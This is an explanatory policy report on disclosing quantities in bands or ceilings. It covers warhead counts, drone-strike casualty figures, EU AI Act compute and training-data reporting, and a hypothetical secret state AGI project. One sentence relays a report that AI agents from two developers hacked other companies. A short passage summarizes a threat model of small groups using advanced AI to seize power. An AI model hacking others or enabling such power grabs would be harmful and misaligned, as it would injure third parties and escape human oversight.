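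Because Britain published only ceilings, outsiders could not tell whether it was on course for 180 warheads. In 2011 the defence secretary said that dismantling 45 warheads would take about 15 years, or three a year. At that rate the stockpile would have fallen to about 195 by 2021. But the Federation of American Scientists' *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* (2021) concluded that it had never dropped below 225. Both numbers were consistent with "no more than 225". Narrow yearly bands would have been more informative, since a report of 220–229 every year would have shown that the reductions had stalled.

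Freedman thinks the simplest explanation is that Britain dropped the target because meeting it had proved "difficult or expensive". The timing supports him, because the deadline was only a few years away and ministers would soon have had to meet the target or admit that they had missed it. His explanation is compatible with the official one, since a government that believes threats are growing has less reason to spend money on dismantling warheads. If the Federation's estimate is right, Britain had also already reached its old ceiling of 225 and could not add a warhead without raising it.

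The same review ended the limit of 120 operational warheads and the limits of 40 warheads and eight missiles on each submarine, according to *Going Ballistic*, by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank. Ministers argued that uncertainty about these numbers "complicates the calculations of potential aggressors" and makes a surprise attack less tempting.

That argument has some merit, because Britain normally keeps one armed submarine at sea, and an enemy designing missile defenses would want to know how many warheads it carries. But British governments had published a limit for each submarine since 1993, and the review did not claim that this had done any harm. Freedman infers that the government wanted more operational warheads. If so, continuing to publish would have meant announcing every increase. A writer for the British American Security Information Council (BASIC)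 called the change "a veil of secrecy" that would let ministers alter policy without publicity.

Outsiders can still calculate an upper limit from the hardware. Britain's next submarines, due in the early 2030s, will carry eight operational missiles, and each missile can hold up to eight warheads. One submarine could therefore carry at most 64 warheads, compared with the old limit of 40.

The lost figures also make it harder to judge the program's progress. *Delays, Deferment and Continuous at Sea Deterrence*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, argues that reduced transparency has made it hard for the public to debate the program's delays and budget problems. The overall ceiling of 260 warheads remains public, and the UK Government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), written for members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, says Britain will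 continue to publish it.

### France drops its ceiling

France had a ceiling too. In 2008 it cut its arsenal to fewer than 300 warheads, half its Cold War maximum, according to the French Ministry of Armed Forces' *La dissuasion nucléaire française*. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) gives an estimate of about 290.

President Emmanuel Macron ended the policy on March 2, 2026, in a speech at the Île Longue submarine base. He said that he had ordered an increase in the number of warheads, and that France would no longer give figures for its arsenal, "to cut short any speculation" (Macron, 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*). A month later, either a member of the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, or a witness before it described the increase as a break with more than three decades of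 cuts or stability.

If the estimate of 290 was right, France had room for only about nine more warheads under its old ceiling. Macron could have announced a higher ceiling, as Britain did. By giving no number, he avoided saying how large the increase would be and left himself free to order a further increase quietly.

Secrecy seems more likely to encourage speculation than to stop it, because analysts now have no official limit to check their estimates against. But the ministry's brochure describes four missile submarines and two squadrons of nuclear-capable Rafale jets, and analysts can still estimate how many warheads these could carry.

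The ministry maintains that France still offers "adequate transparency" about its doctrine, organization, capabilities and modernization plans, and that it still keeps its forces at the lowest level its security allows. The public could never fully check the promise about force levels, but the ceiling set a number that France could be seen to exceed. Without the ceiling, an arsenal of either 320 or 450 warheads would be consistent with that promise.

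In both countries, the ceiling lasted only until the government wanted more warheads than the ceiling allowed. Two cases can't show how much of the change came from the ceilings, because both governments also believed that the world had become more dangerous. But a limit that a government sets for itself is weak evidence of what it will do later, because the government can change the limit when its policy changes.

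### American swings between exact figures and silence

The United States has alternated between publishing exact warhead numbers and publishing none. In May 2010 the Obama administration announced that the US stockpile had contained 5,113 warheads in September 2009. Regular updates followed, with the count falling to 3,822 by September 2017. The Trump administration then kept the number secret. The Federation of American Scientists saw Britain as following that decision in 2021.

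The Biden administration resumed publication in October 2021 with a figure of 3,750 for September 2020. It also released the figures for the two missing years, 3,785 for 2018 and 3,805 for 2019. The secrecy had concealed changes of less than 2%. The administration published no further figures until July 2024, when it gave 3,748 for September 2023.

Unlike in the British and French cases, the American number was not about to exceed a published limit when officials stopped releasing it. Voluntary disclosure can also end because a new administration sees less value in it. A band might have been easier to maintain. In bands of 500, the United States would have reported 3,500–3,999 for each of these dates from 2017 to 2023. That would have hidden the small yearly changes but still shown other countries that it was not building up its arsenal.

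The Federation also argued that a country hiding its own numbers is in a poor position to criticize China and Russia for hiding theirs.

### Deaths in US air strikes

On July 1, 2016, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released figures for US counterterrorism strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, which the government classed as areas of active hostilities. It reported that 473 strikes between January 20, 2009, and the end of 2015 killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants.

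These ranges express uncertainty, so they are not bands. The two numbers differed because officials had conflicting or incomplete evidence about some of the dead.

Independent counts of civilian deaths were much higher. ODNI acknowledged that estimates by non-governmental organizations ran from more than 200 to slightly more than 900. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British organization that tracked the strikes, put the number at 380 to 801, so its lowest figure was more than three times the government's highest.

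When two ranges meant to measure the same quantity don't overlap, at least one side has underestimated its uncertainty or the two are counting different things. Both explanations are plausible here. The organizations relied heavily on news reports and local witnesses, who might not know that a victim belonged to an armed group. The government had intelligence that outsiders lacked, but it was judging its own strikes. It denied treating every man of military age near a target as a combatant.

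The government also concealed a great deal by publishing one range for seven years and several countries. It gave no list of strikes, so nobody could compare its findings with an independent investigation of a particular attack. A Yemeni parliamentary inquiry found that a strike on the village of al-Majalah in December 2009 had killed 41 civilians. If that is correct, the deaths from this one strike would equal between 35% and 64% of the government's total for all 473. Readers could not tell whether officials had counted those 41 people as non-combatants, as combatants or not at all. A breakdown by strike would have been more useful than a narrower range.

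On the day ODNI released the figures, President Obama signed Executive Order 13732, which required the Director of National Intelligence to publish the number of strikes and deaths every year by May 1. ODNI released the figures for 2016 in January 2017, the day before Obama left office. It reported 53 strikes that killed 431 to 441 combatants and one non-combatant.

No further report appeared under the order. The Trump administration let the May 2018 deadline pass, and on March 6, 2019, President Trump revoked the reporting requirement by executive order. His officials called the requirement superfluous.

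They could cite a 2017 law that requires the Defense Department to report each year on civilians killed in US military operations. A president cannot cancel that requirement by executive order. But the law does not cover strikes by the CIA, which ran the drone campaign in Pakistan, so the revocation ended the only regular public count that included CIA strikes.

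## Ranges and orders of magnitude in AI regulation, 2023 to 2026

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a 200-tonne threshold to decide which plants face routine inspection. AI laws use similar thresholds to decide which models face extra rules. Lawmakers usually base these thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

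A threshold is the coarsest possible band because it sorts models into only two groups. A model above 10²⁶ FLOP could have been trained with slightly more compute than that or fifty times as much. As companies train larger models, more models fall into the upper group, and readers learn less from knowing that a model is in it.

### Compute lines in American and European law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, set the first American threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Companies training a model above it had to tell the federal government about the training, their security measures and their safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

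The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department finished the rule. Companies had sent their reports only to the government.

The European Union uses two thresholds for training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as "general-purpose" if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks.

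Neither European compute threshold is conclusive. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both use the 10²⁶ threshold that the federal government had abandoned.

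| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Main duty above the line | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023–2025 | 10²⁶ | report to the federal government | nothing |
| EU, general-purpose | 10²³ | document the model, summarize its training data | the data summary |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks | the model's place on an official list |
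| California and New York | 10²⁶ | publish safety documents, with the heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue | the safety documents |

None of these rules requires a company to publish its training compute, but readers can still infer a range from the duties a company accepts. If it treats a model as a systemic risk in Europe but not as a frontier model in California, the model probably used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. This range is approximate because the laws may count compute differently.

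The Commission explained its choice of 10²³, whereas Congress gave no reason for the widths of its surveillance bands. The Commission wanted a line near the typical compute for a model with one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The guidelines list eight models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters, which used between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The choice of 10²³ is reasonable, but compute varies almost ninefold across these examples, so a model's size alone is a poor guide to which side of the line it falls on.

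### Two significant figures and a 30% error

A developer that notifies the European Commission must give its compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Rounding to two figures changes a number by at most about 5%. However, the Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so the second digit adds little information. With a reported figure of 2.3 × 10²⁵, the true value could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵.

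The margin matters most near a threshold. A developer could estimate 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.2 × 10²⁵, and so fail to notify the Commission about a model above the threshold. To reduce this risk, the guidelines state that developers whose estimates fall short should keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life. Developers should also document their assumptions and uncertainties, which would help the Commission investigate an estimate that looked suspiciously low.

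Decisions about what to count could change a reported figure more than rounding does. For the 10²⁵ threshold, a developer must include the compute it used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples it discarded. It can leave out failed experiments and the compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs it used to train a smaller one. A small model could therefore have a modest official figure even though its abilities came largely from a model that took far more compute to train.

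### Different precision for different readers

The EU also has a more detailed reporting system, which gives some readers exact-looking figures and others only ranges. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which specifies what each of three groups may see:

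- the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models
- national authorities, which supervise AI in each member country
- downstream companies, which build products on another company's model

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | two significant figures | order of magnitude | nothing |
| Number of parameters | two significant figures | one of eight ranges | the same range |
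| Training time | days and chip-days, one significant figure | one of four ranges | nothing |
| Amount of training data | two significant figures | one significant figure | nothing |
| Training energy | two significant figures | two significant figures | nothing |
| Compute for a benchmark task | two significant figures | two significant figures | nothing |

The required numbers of significant figures are minimums, so a company may give more. The four ranges for training time are less than one month, one to three months, three to six months, and more than six months.

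The eight ranges for parameters are 1–500 million, 500 million–5 billion, 5–15 billion, 15–50 billion, 50–100 billion, 100–500 billion, 500 billion–1 trillion, and more than 1 trillion. Apart from the first and last, they resemble proportional bands, with upper edges between two and ten times their lower edges. The ranges are least informative about the largest models, because a model with 1.1 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion fall in the same range.

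National authorities and downstream companies receive the same parameter ranges, so they can't narrow a figure by comparing the ranges they received. A national authority might want more detail than a downstream company, but giving it differently spaced ranges would create the overlapping bands that Congress avoided with its one-format rule.

The rule for reporting the order of magnitude is less precise. The form gives "10²⁴" as an example but does not specify whether to round down or to the nearest power of ten. If a company rounds down, an entry of "10²⁵" puts the model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If it rounds to the nearest power, the same entry could mean as little as 3.2 × 10²⁴, and a national authority could not tell whether the model exceeded the threshold. Adding a sentence to the form that specifies the rounding method would fix this.

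The public sees none of these entries by default. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the code, companies provide the information when the AI Office requests it, for itself or for a national authority. The Office can request only what is strictly necessary, and recipients must keep it confidential. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing some of it. Downstream companies receive the information meant for them without going through the AI Office.

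### Working back from energy to compute

The form gives national authorities a heavily rounded figure for compute but gives training energy to two significant figures. This is a flaw because energy use depends closely on compute, so the authorities could use the energy figure to estimate compute more precisely than the rounding is meant to allow.

The guidelines estimate compute *C* by multiplying the number of chips *N*, the time *L* for which they run, their peak speed *H* and the share *U* of that speed they achieve in practice:

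*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

The energy *E* is the number of chips times the running time times the power *P* that each chip draws, including its share of servers and cooling:

*E* = *N* × *L* × *P*

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the number of chips and the running time:

*C* = *E* × *H* × *U* / *P*

A reader who knows the energy therefore doesn't need to know how many chips the company used or for how long. The chip type gives the peak speed, and the reader can estimate the other two quantities from ordinary practice.

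In Model H, one of the European Commission's eight examples, the developer used H100 chips for 370,000 chip-hours. The Commission calculated the model's compute as 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, based on a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% utilization. If the company rounded down, a national authority would see only "10²³", which could mean anything from 10²³ to 10²⁴.

Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. If servers, networking and cooling brought the total to 1,300 watts per chip, the company would report about 480 megawatt-hours of energy. A national authority that did not know the actual power or utilization might assume 1,100 to 1,500 watts and 30% to 50% utilization. The table shows what the authority could work out from those assumptions, with the power scaled down for the older A100, which Nvidia rates at up to 400 watts.

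| What the authority knows | Possible compute (FLOP) | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Order of magnitude only | 1.0–10 × 10²³ | 10 |
| Energy, and that the chip was an A100 or H100 | 1.8–7.8 × 10²³ | 4.3 |
| Energy, and that the chip was an H100 | 3.4–7.8 × 10²³ | 2.3 |
| Energy, chip, power and utilization | 6.5–6.6 × 10²³ | 1.02 |

In this example, the energy entry undoes most of the rounding. Combined with the chip type, it narrows the range from a factor of ten to a factor of about 2.3, slightly wider than the factor of 1.9 that the Commission's 30% margin allows in the figure the AI Office receives.

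National authorities may well learn the chip type. Under the form, only the AI Office receives the breakdown of chip-days, but national authorities receive a description of how the company measured its energy and compute. A company that used the hardware method could hardly explain its calculation without naming the chip, and a full explanation might also include the utilization.

The estimate would be less accurate if the company used chips the authority knew little about, or did much of its training with 8-bit numbers. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the guidelines count both equally. The energy figure might also cover experiments that the compute figure leaves out. A company that rents its chips can enter "N/A" for energy if its supplier does not provide the information needed to estimate it.

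The simplest remedy would be to round energy to its order of magnitude as well. For Model H, the authority would then know only that the energy was between 100 and 1,000 megawatt-hours. Under the same assumptions about the H100, that much energy would correspond to between about 7 × 10²² and 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This range contains the whole official band, so the energy figure would not narrow the band.

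### A second route through the benchmark task

Even without the energy entry, national authorities could often estimate compute from two other items, the amount of training data and the compute for a benchmark task. One such task the European Commission suggests is generating 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Its example figures are 5.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for a benchmark result and 3 × 10¹³ tokens for the size of a dataset. These figures need not describe the same model, but suppose they did.

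1. Dividing 5.1 × 10¹⁷ by 100,000 gives 5.1 × 10¹² FLOP for each token the model generates.
2. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, because the model must also work backward through its calculations to adjust its parameters. That makes about 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per token.
3. Multiplying by 3 × 10¹³ tokens gives about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The dataset's size is given to only one significant figure, so it could be from 2.5 × 10¹³ to 3.5 × 10¹³ tokens. The compute would then be between about 3.8 × 10²⁶ and 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the top of the range is only 1.4 times the bottom.

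This method depends on knowing how often the developer reuses its data. Model G in the Commission's guidelines was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. An authority that assumed a single pass would underestimate its compute by a factor of 164. The method also omits compute used to generate synthetic data or for later training by trial and error, which can be a large part of the total for some models.

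These leaks are less serious than they would be in a public report, because national authorities are legally required to keep the information confidential and may never request all the relevant items. But if the authorities can be trusted with a close estimate of training compute, the form could include one. If the aim is to limit the damage when one of many national offices is hacked or careless, the energy and benchmark entries defeat that aim.

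### Public ranges for training data

The public receives one set of ranges, in the summaries of training data that developers of general-purpose models must publish. Developers fill in a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), ticking one of three ranges for each type of data.

| Type of data | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
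|---|---|---|---|
| Text | under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion–10 trillion | over 10 trillion |
| Images | under 1 million | 1 million–1 billion | over 1 billion |
| Audio or video | under 10,000 hours | 10,000–1 million | over 1 million |

The top of the middle range for text is 10,000 times its bottom, a far larger ratio than in any closed parameter range except the lowest. The Commission chose what it called "very broad ranges" to protect trade secrets, since competitors could learn from the exact mix of a company's data. That explains why it withheld the mix, but it is a weaker reason for reporting totals in such broad ranges, because totals do not reveal the mix.

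The lowest text range will rarely apply to language models, most of which will fall in the other two. The guidelines estimate the compute of a typical language model as six times its parameters times its training tokens. To reach 10²³ FLOP in one pass over a billion tokens, a model would need nearly 17 trillion parameters. The lowest range could still apply to an image generator trained on little text.

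Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared 11 published summaries available by July 2026 and found six in the highest range for text, five in the middle and none in the lowest. The highest range included both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. The range did not show whether OpenAI used twice as much text as SmolLM3-3B's developer or a hundred times as much.

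The ranges also don't show growth among the largest developers. OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" for GPT-5.2, released in the EU in December 2025, and again for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) puts that model in the same range, and in the highest range for images, audio and video. OpenAI could have used less text each time, or several times more, and still ticked the same range.

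Developers can volunteer more than a range. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) ticks the same text range for its Apertus 1.5 models but adds "17 trillion tokens". The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, so the Commission's formula gives about 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one pass over the text. That is below the 10²⁵ threshold, although training on images and audio would add to it. With only the range, a reader could calculate that the text needed more than 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP but could not tell whether the model was above or below the threshold.

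Open Future, a digital-rights group, objected in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the template accepts broad ranges instead of precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. But the total number of tokens matters less to copyright holders than whether a dataset includes their work. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found no developer that had listed the specific websites it crawled, even though the template asks for the main ones (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

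### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

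Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some leading developers how they protect their models from theft, and more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. The Commission also contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary. In October, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies. None of these reports concerns the accuracy of anyone's compute figures.

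More summaries have appeared since enforcement began. AIAL had found 39 by August 7, and its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later reached 80. The list also included 46 models that AIAL believed should have a summary but did not. Some of the increase may reflect a wider search. Developers of models released before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to publish.

The AI Office can check the range a developer ticks by requesting the underlying number of tokens, which the documentation form records to two significant figures. But under the current template, it can't require a developer in the highest range, "More than 10 trillion", to publish a more precise figure. That range covers both 11 trillion tokens and 200 trillion, so the public would learn more only if the Commission changed the ranges or developers volunteered their totals.

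## Training compute and chip counts of a secret AI project

Europe's AI rules make companies report the size of their models, mostly to regulators. A government that built advanced AI in secret would decide for itself what to publish, as Britain and France do about their warheads. It could describe the project's scale by giving the training compute of its largest model and the number of AI chips the project uses.

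### What published plans ask a project to disclose

Several researchers have outlined national or allied projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work. None appears to have proposed reporting a project's figures in numerical bands.

*AI-enabled coups*, from the research organization Forethought, comes closest to a disclosure rule. It warns that a few people in control of the most capable AI could use it to seize a country, and says AI projects should disclose what their systems can do, who uses them, "for what, and with how much compute". For military work and AI research, trusted outsiders would receive this information and the public would see a redacted version. Where publication would endanger national security, the information should still reach many of the project's employees, government officials, legislators from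 every major party, and expert bodies. Independent auditors would check that the information was accurate and the redactions justified.

A band could be one of those redactions. Legislators might see a count of 340,000 chips while the public saw a range of 100,000–999,999. But the recommendations don't specify a format for any number.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for a project led by the United States and its allies. Members would need permission to train their own models above 10²⁷ FLOP. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The draft has no clause on publishing the size of those runs or the number of chips. It sets the share of the project's compute on US territory at 50%, so anyone who counted the compute there could double it to get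 the total.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) calls for reports at regular intervals, whenever compute passes set thresholds, and whenever the project detects a worrying capability. If each threshold were ten times the last, the thresholds would work like the edges of proportional bands, and the government could tell the public each time the project crossed one.

### Legislators, the public and rivals

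The main argument for publishing bands is that a secret build-up of compute could otherwise go unnoticed. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to check how the executive uses AI. Legislators could read a published band without a security clearance, compare it with the funding they had approved, and ask why it had changed.

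*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that companies may be able to make their leading models much more capable internally without outsiders knowing, which would leave policymakers unsure whether they needed emergency measures. The paper recommends that governments require companies to disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans. The uncertainty would be greater with a secret state project, which might never release a product for outsiders to test.

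The main argument against publishing is that rivals would read the figures too. A government that learned it was a year behind might spend more, steal the models or cut corners on safety, while one that learned it was ahead could move only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. The FBI similarly argued that even small changes in surveillance figures would be useful to adversaries. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that reporting AI activity can threaten privacy and trade secrets, and that the privacy concern is especially relevant to governments and militaries.

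Secrecy can also intensify a race, because a rival that knows nothing about a project may assume the worst and build to match it. A truthful band with a low upper limit would then reassure the rival. Which effect is stronger depends on what the rival would otherwise believe, and nobody outside its government is likely to know that. A rival with spies and satellites probably already knows roughly how many chips the project has, so publishing a coarse band for chips should help the public more than the rival. Training compute is much harder to observe by satellite, so publishing it would reveal more.

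### One project under four rules

A hypothetical secret project has 340,000 chips at three sites, all Nvidia H100s, and its largest training run used 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows what the public would see under four reporting rules. The fixed-width bands are 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP wide for training compute and 100,000 wide for chip counts.

| Rule | Largest run (FLOP) | Top divided by bottom | Chips | Top divided by bottom |
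|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, ratio 10 | 1–10 × 10²⁶ | 10 | 100,000–999,999 | 10 |
| Proportional, ratio √10 | 3.2–10 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 | 316,228–999,999 | 3.2 |
| Fixed-width | 5–7.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 | 300,000–399,999 | 1.3 |
| Ceiling | no more than 10 × 10²⁶ | no limit | no more than 500,000 | no limit |

Two bands of ratio √10 (about 3.16) fit exactly into one band of ratio 10. The narrower band always reduces the worst possible error, but its midpoint can be a worse guess. For the chip count, the geometric midpoint is about 316,000 with a ratio of 10, which is close to the true count, and about 562,000 with a ratio of √10, which is far too high.

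Fixed-width bands would conceal less as the project became more powerful, even if they looked like a fair compromise in the first year. If the largest run grew fivefold a year, it would reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP after one year and 15 × 10²⁷ after two. The band would then be 15–15.25 × 10²⁷, which gives the number to within 2%.

The ceiling would have to rise within four months, because a run growing at that rate would pass 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Britain kept its ceiling of 225 warheads for more than a decade before raising it. A government that had to raise an AI ceiling two or three times a year would have many more occasions to abandon it.

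### What the three sites add to the total

Suppose the sites hold 210,000, 85,000 and 45,000 chips, and the government publishes a band for each site as well as for the total.

With a ratio of 10, the largest site is in the 100,000–999,999 band and the other two are in the 10,000–99,999 band. Together the sites must hold at least 120,000 chips, so readers can raise the lower bound on the total from 100,000 to 120,000 but learn nothing else about it.

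Bands of ratio √10 leak far more:

- largest site: 100,000–316,227
- each smaller site: 31,623–99,999
- total: 316,228–999,999

The three sites can hold at most 516,225 chips together, so the total must be between 316,228 and 516,225. The top of the range is now 1.6 times the bottom instead of 3.2 times. The two smaller sites together hold at most 199,998 chips, so readers can also infer that the largest holds at least 116,230.

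How much the site bands reveal about the total depends on how the project spreads its chips. If it had put about 113,000 at each of the three sites, every site would fall in the 100,000–999,999 band under the wider rule, so the total would have to be at least 300,000. This minimum is nearly as informative as the one from a band of ratio √10.

Publishing locations with site figures would also show saboteurs where to go and analysts where to point a camera. A government could publish the number of sites without naming them, but it would first need to define "site". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, typically within 10 km, and share a hardware owner or operator. Under a looser definition, a government could report the same buildings as one site or five.

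### How long a band lasts

A number that grows steadily will eventually leave any band. If it grows *g*-fold a year from the bottom of a band, *a*, it reaches the top, *ra*, after *t* years, when *a* × *g*ᵗ = *ra*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

*t* = ln *r* / ln *g*

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute crosses a band of ratio 10 in ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.4 years. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is four- to sixfold, which gives a range of 1.3 to 1.7 years.

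Other measures of AI's scale grow more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising 2.5-fold a year, and the record capacity of a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

| Quantity | Growth a year | Months in a band of ratio 10 | Months in a band of ratio √10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× | 17 | 9 |
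| Capacity of the largest site | 3.3× | 23 | 12 |
| Capacity of chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 30 | 15 |

These are averages for smooth growth, but a project's largest run stays the same size for months and then jumps when a bigger one finishes. If each band's upper limit is ten times its lower limit, a run ten times larger than the last always moves the project's figure up one band, and a run three times larger does so about half the time.

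The formula also shows how much a rival could learn about its place in a race. If compute grows fivefold a year and the rival knows only a band whose top is 10 times its bottom, its uncertainty about the project's position spans about 1.4 years of ordinary growth. With a ratio of √10, the uncertainty falls to under nine months, which might be enough for the rival to judge whether it could safely pause.

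A rival learns the most about a project's compute when the reported band changes. If the government reports every six months and the figure moves from the 10²⁶ band to the 10²⁷ band, the new figure is probably between 10²⁷ and 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, because compute growing at the usual rate rises by a factor of 2.2 in six months. With yearly reports, the likely range would extend to 5 × 10²⁷. Reporting less often therefore makes the figure harder to estimate after a band change, while widening the bands would not.

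Growth in training compute may slow. Epoch AI found that the time companies spend on a frontier training run has grown 1.4-fold a year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Companies would reach that limit around 2027. If they found no other way to make up the lost growth, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year and take 1.8 years to go from the bottom of a tenfold band to the top.

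A government could also define the edges of a band relative to the largest training run at the time, instead of as fixed numbers of operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) studied thresholds defined this way. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run, so the imagined project could report "one to three times the largest known run". That wording would not go out of date as fast as a fixed band. However, it depends on an outside estimate that may be wrong, and it reveals who is ahead, which is what rivals most want to know.

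Fixed band edges also become less informative over time, as the legal thresholds do, because more models pass them each year. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025 and projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. An official statement that a project had passed 10²⁶ would have been startling in early 2025, but by 2030 it would hardly distinguish a national program from an ordinary company.

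### Cheaper thinking inside an unchanged band

Compute and chip counts also don't reflect improvements in what each chip can do. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. For example, reaching 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

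At that rate, the cost of a given level of performance falls tenfold in under 11 months. Training compute takes 1.4 years to cross a band whose top is ten times its bottom, and in that time the cost falls about 39-fold. People who saw only the compute band could miss most of the change in the project's capabilities.

The 13-fold figure measures the fall in the price of running models, not of training them, and is not a growth rate for the project itself. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, which would not help a government with a fixed stock of hardware. The decline also slows with time, and Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a performance level is new, but only 4.7-fold two years later. Other measurements vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier finding of a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics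 test and a 3.2-fold fall on another.

Epoch AI also tracks hardware prices, which allows a rough adjustment. AI chips deliver about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar each year. Dividing the 13-fold and 4.7-fold rates by 1.5 leaves between threefold and ninefold. Some of this still reflects pricing, but most of the rest should come from better software, which a state project could use too. So the project might keep exactly 340,000 chips for a year and report the same band, but be able to do several times as much work by the end of the year.

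### What outsiders can already estimate

A band tells readers something new only if it rules out part of the range they already thought possible. Epoch AI's *Estimation* defines three confidence levels for training compute estimates, each with a 90% interval. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The table applies these intervals to the imagined run, assuming that the outside estimate is centered on the true figure.

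| Confidence | Outside range (FLOP) | Top divided by bottom | After adding a band of ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 2 × 10²⁶–1.8 × 10²⁷ | 9 | 5 |
| Likely | 6 × 10²⁵–6 × 10²⁷ | 100 | 10 |
| Speculative | 1.9 × 10²⁵–1.9 × 10²⁸ | about 960 | 10 |

A band of ratio 10 is thus about as wide as the range outsiders already have for a well-documented public model, but it would be a great improvement for a secret project. Epoch AI rates even its training compute estimate for GPT-4, which millions of people have used, as only speculative. Analysts can sometimes infer compute from a model's benchmark scores, but a secret project might not publish any.

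Chips are easier to count from outside because they need buildings, power and cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts find data centers in satellite images, count the fans on the cooling equipment and work out how much power the computers inside can draw. The power estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in 80% of cases. One entry in Epoch AI's data center list, *Google Omaha*, puts that site at 237 megawatts and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s.

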